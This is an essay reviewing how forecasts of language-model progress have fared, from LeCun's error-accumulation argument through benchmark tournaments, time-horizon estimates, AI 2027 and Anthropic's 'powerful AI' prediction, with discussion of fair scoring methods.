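In 2023 Yann LeCun described seven gears in a ring, each meshing with its two neighbours, and asked which way the seventh would turn if someone turned the third clockwise. None of them can move, because neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears. GPT-4 tended to miss this, but found the answer when a user added that the problem came from LeCun, who doubted its abilities. An ability that appears after a hint is present but unreliable, and reliability has since improved.

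His most general argument was that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is

(1 − e)^n

Reasoning models became more accurate when they wrote more, and OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem using over 100 billion tokens. These results contradict the prediction that long answers will almost always be wrong because errors accumulate. If each token independently had a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer would be 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

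The formula fails because it assumes that no mistake can ever be undone. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a chance r of noticing and recovering at each token. Over a long answer, the share of time it spends off track settles at

e ÷ (e + r)

If e is one in a thousand and r is one in a hundred, that is 9%, however long the answer gets. LeCun's formula is the special case where r is zero. It may be nearly right for work in which a model gets no sign that it has made a mistake, such as writing a business plan whose flaws won't show for two years. On this reading, his argument becomes the verifiability objection, which can be tested by measuring whether models' accuracy on open-ended work rises or falls as they spend longer on it.

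LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up best. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without training. Self-driving cars now carry passengers, but their developers needed far more than 20 hours of driving data, and time horizons have grown much more slowly in self-driving than in software. A robot that learned an unfamiliar household chore in an afternoon would be good evidence against these claims, particularly if it relied mainly on a language model.

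In late 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that builds world models, systems that learn how their surroundings behave from video and other sensor data. Such systems may be necessary for robots. But the projections are about intellectual work, and a model could do nearly all of that without being able to do household chores. The lack of a world model, which is his objection, would delay AGI in that sense only if it also held models back in office work or science.

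## How earlier projections turned out

Forecasters have published dated predictions about language models since at least 2020, and enough deadlines have passed to check them. Finnveden's trend lines predicted GPT-4's average score fairly accurately. Most later forecasts of test scores and revenue were too low, while the boldest forecasts about AI taking over research have so far predicted faster progress than has occurred.

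### Scoring a forecast fairly

Forecasters have to fix the measure, the rules and the date in advance, because a small change in any of them can change whether a forecast turns out too high or too low. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on the platform Hypermind, where professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that they expected a score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The record on that date was 50.3%, a result for the Minerva model that Google published the same day. The record the day before was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier.

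The size of a miss also depends on the scale. The record on MATH stood at 6.9% when the contest began. In percentage points, scores rose 7.5 times as much as the forecasters expected. On the S-curve scale, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), they rose from −2.60 to 0.01, against a forecast of −1.93:

actual gain ÷ predicted gain = 2.61 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 3.9

That is still a bad miss. The actual result also fell in the far tail of the forecasters' range, which matters more than its distance from their central guess.

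A forecast should also beat a simple trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological risks. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such programs. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the program that extended the trend.

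A projected date can be wrong because of the assumed rate of progress, the threshold or the estimate of where models stand today, and each error needs a different correction. When Kokotajlo's group changed its forecast in April 2026, it corrected the rate by shortening the doubling time and the threshold by cutting the required horizon from three years to one. Faster progress alone would have justified only the first change.

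### Test scores that came early

The contest forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They expected a record of 57%, but it was 68%, again in the far tail of their forecast. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition test, and slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

A separate forecast suggests that they were not careless. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Part of the problem was that too few models had been tested on MATH to show a trend. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at what had happened to other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, scores rose from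 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Forecasts improved once people knew about the jump. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Steinhardt had listed most of the sources of improvement but forgot that developers usually train bigger models on more text. Metaculus forecasters did about as well as Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

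The 2022 tournament shows how superforecasters compared with experts in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

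The experts did better, but they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The same order held in 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that AI experts underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it more. Todd, who wrote the original version of 80,000 Hours' guide to the debate, also scored personal forecasts made after joining an expert panel in August 2025. Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark,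 Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the record was already 53% at the end of 2025. Todd's forecasts on both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated gains near the bottom of a benchmark. On an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

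The forecasts for mathematical research contained a different kind of error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly in the belief that AI would find new insights much harder than difficult problems with known answers. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by that month models had reached 94% on FrontierMath. Todd had underestimated the rate of progress and also overestimated how capable AI would need to be to do original mathematics.

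### A formula and 421 people

Forecasters can test a method on old data before using it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods this way, using 38 models, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next group.

Two of the methods predicted benchmark scores directly, from either training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either PC-1 or Elo rating, and then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. PC-1 is the single number that best summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks. The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

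Predicting PC-1 from release date, then benchmark score from PC-1, gave the smallest typical error, 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo in place of PC-1 gave 9.5, and predicting the score directly from the date gave 12.5. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the scores needed for PC-1.

They then forecast three benchmarks for January 2026. A survey run by the AI Digest had asked people about the same benchmarks for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the medians of its 421 participants alongside the results:

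| Benchmark | Formula | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The formula's forecasts for the first two assume that developers give the model the best available tools and instructions. With only simple tools and instructions, the forecasts were 54% and 55%. The RE-Bench forecast used scores from runs with little work on tools and instructions, which may explain part of the miss. A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of a human expert. The formula's best estimate for when models would reach that score was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Models passed it before the end of 2025. That was within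 the range, but the range spans almost eight years, so the result is only weak evidence that the formula is accurate.

The Cybench miss of 16 points was much larger than the errors in the back-test. Some of the back-test periods were only two months long, so they were weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be ten months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted their curves mostly to models that predated reasoning models, but their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high.

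The formula was slightly closer than the human forecasters on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the forecasters were much closer on RE-Bench. The forecasters were at a disadvantage because many answered before OpenAI announced o3's scores. Epoch AI suspects that some underestimated Cybench scores because they didn't extend the existing trend and thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd's panel, which started months later, expected lower scores for the end of 2026.

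### Time horizons, forecast too long and then too short

In August 2025, Greenblatt revised a forecast in the wrong direction, lowering the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Greenblatt made the change after GPT-5 fell far short of the eight-hour horizon that had seemed possible by then, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years.

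At that pace, horizons would have grown from the original estimate for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, to about 15 hours by late November 2026. Starting from METR's later estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes, they would have reached about 24 hours. According to the report that Faisal cites, the actual figure was about a working week, or 40 hours. Greenblatt had first forecast growth that was too fast, then corrected to a pace that was too slow. In 2026, in Redwood Research's essay on easy-to-verify software tasks, Greenblatt raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, a little above the estimate from the start of 2025.

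In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she said her forecast had been much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

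A result of 40 hours is at the top of her January range. Measured from Opus 4.5, it represents 3.1 doublings, compared with 2.3 in her January forecast and 4.4 in her March guess. Unless METR reports a much longer horizon before 31 December, the March guess will turn out to be further off than the January forecast. Simply extending the 131-day doubling time that METR published two weeks after the January forecast gives about 40 hours for the end of the year.

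The measurements are too uncertain to support a strong conclusion from this. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it had before November, and the newer figure comes from a different set of tasks. ErnestScribbler also found that the human times could be off by a factor of up to 2.3, which is larger than the gap between 24 and 40 hours. Still, both forecasters reacted strongly to one new model, and both would have been more accurate if they had changed their forecasts by less.

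### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. It includes many numerical predictions, so its writers could grade it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they had predicted for 2025 were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change that takes 12 months in the scenario would take more than 18. Using data up to July, they put the pace at about 75%, at which the same change would take 16 months.

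Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as in the scenario. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

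Coding uplift was also behind the forecast, but mostly because the forecast had started too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo had come to think that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of that year was close to their old estimate for the start of the scenario. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence about how fast uplift was growing.

The forecast for time horizons shows why forecasters need to record exactly what they predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, so by that measure the forecast was almost perfect. But the group had published a graph with an error in it, and the curve on that graph was about 50% too fast, since time horizons grew at only 0.66 times its pace.

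The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the grouped figure was the better guide and made it their headline number. Todd adds that the scenario described the course its writers considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected somewhat slower progress than the scenario described.

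By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had projected for five months later, based on METR's estimate for Anthropic. If METR's estimate is right, the scenario projected progress that was too fast on several early measures but too slow on this speed-up, the measure most important to its story.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks at a time, and run as a very large number of copies. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who still thought in August 2025 that things were "pretty well on track".

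Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 but gave neither a probability nor a precise test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* proposed a test in late 2025. The test requires powerful AI to be able to automate virtually all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and most remote office jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. The essay gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

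Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Redwood Research worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what the company might expect before then. In that timeline, by September 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks. By December it would fully automate research engineering.

Progress is well behind this timeline. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 35% of its researchers' tasks that take four to eight hours. Redwood Research suggested halving METR's horizons to estimate horizons on a company's internal work, which would reduce a 40-hour horizon to 20 hours. If "many months" means at least 500 hours, models are more than four and a half doublings short, or about 17 months at the latest rate. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR also found that AI could not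 by itself contribute much to the most important parts of training.

Models come much closer to meeting the definition in mathematics, where they now solve problems that had defeated the best people in the field. But the definition requires that level across most disciplines, along with the ability to carry out long projects. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of such a system. The deadline hasn't passed, but meeting it would take a jump far above the trend. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers sometime in 2027, Anthropic's projection may be off by only months.

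The essay's own trend line predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours for the end of 2026, which is 1.3 doublings below the reported level. The timeline the essay built for Anthropic was off by much more.

Once the deadline passes, the forecasts can be scored using their stated probabilities. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If Anthropic meant 50%, as the essay assumes, its forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecast of 6% scores 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive and 0.88 if it does. A forecaster who gives 50% shouldn't be faulted for one miss, but without a stated probability nobody can tell how large the error was.

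Other company leaders have made similar errors. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and Redwood Research thinks this didn't happen in time. As a rule of thumb, Todd says that what leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. By that measure, they were more accurate than superforecasters.

### Revenue and work outside benchmarks

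Several forecasts underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is evidence against the common view that forecasters overrate AI's usefulness because they look too much at benchmarks. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third in that survey, predicted about $17 billion, even though she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In Todd's review, superforecasters expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, a level the two companies passed by July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

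Some of the survey's error came from a starting revenue figure that was too low. The survey used $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the actual figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If participants had tripled the actual figure, they would have predicted $19.2 billion. The rest of the error came from revenue growing 4.8-fold instead of tripling.

Todd may have erred in the other direction, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers at the end of 2026. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The survey participants expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

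In January, Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. She checked these forecasts in August, with the help of two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a model had finished a Pokémon game. She couldn't tell whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party, and saw no sign of one organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

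She did not think this should automatically raise her odds of more extreme events, such as fully automated AI research. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

### Accurate benchmark forecasts and dates for AGI

In the AI Digest survey, half the participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines later predicted the 2025 results very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risk from AI and other technologies by 2100.

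Forecasters can agree on how fast models will improve but disagree on how much improvement AGI requires. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, while Lifland expects it much sooner. Epoch AI attributes much of this disagreement to how they interpret benchmarks, not to different forecasts of the scores. For example, the median participant correctly predicted that models would pass the expert level on RE-Bench in 2025, but the benchmark's tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, and passing that level didn't automate AI research. Predicting the score correctly provided no evidence about how far models still were from AGI.

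The record is also less representative than the number of cases suggests. Todd, Greenblatt, Cotra and the *AI 2027* team all chose which of their own forecasts to review, and people with embarrassing forecasts have less reason to publish a review. Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics. But with so many prominent people making predictions, someone was likely to have predicted almost any outcome.

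Several of the misses also have the same cause. Minerva's result surprised the Hypermind forecasters, Samotsvety and many of the tournament's superforecasters, whose first-round forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024, so these misses are closer to one surprise than to three. Test writers also favour tests that models fail, so record scores start low, and they can't go down. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most six points but too low by as many as 87. Misses on new benchmarks will therefore look worst when progress is fast.

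Few forecasts of AGI itself have reached their target dates. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.
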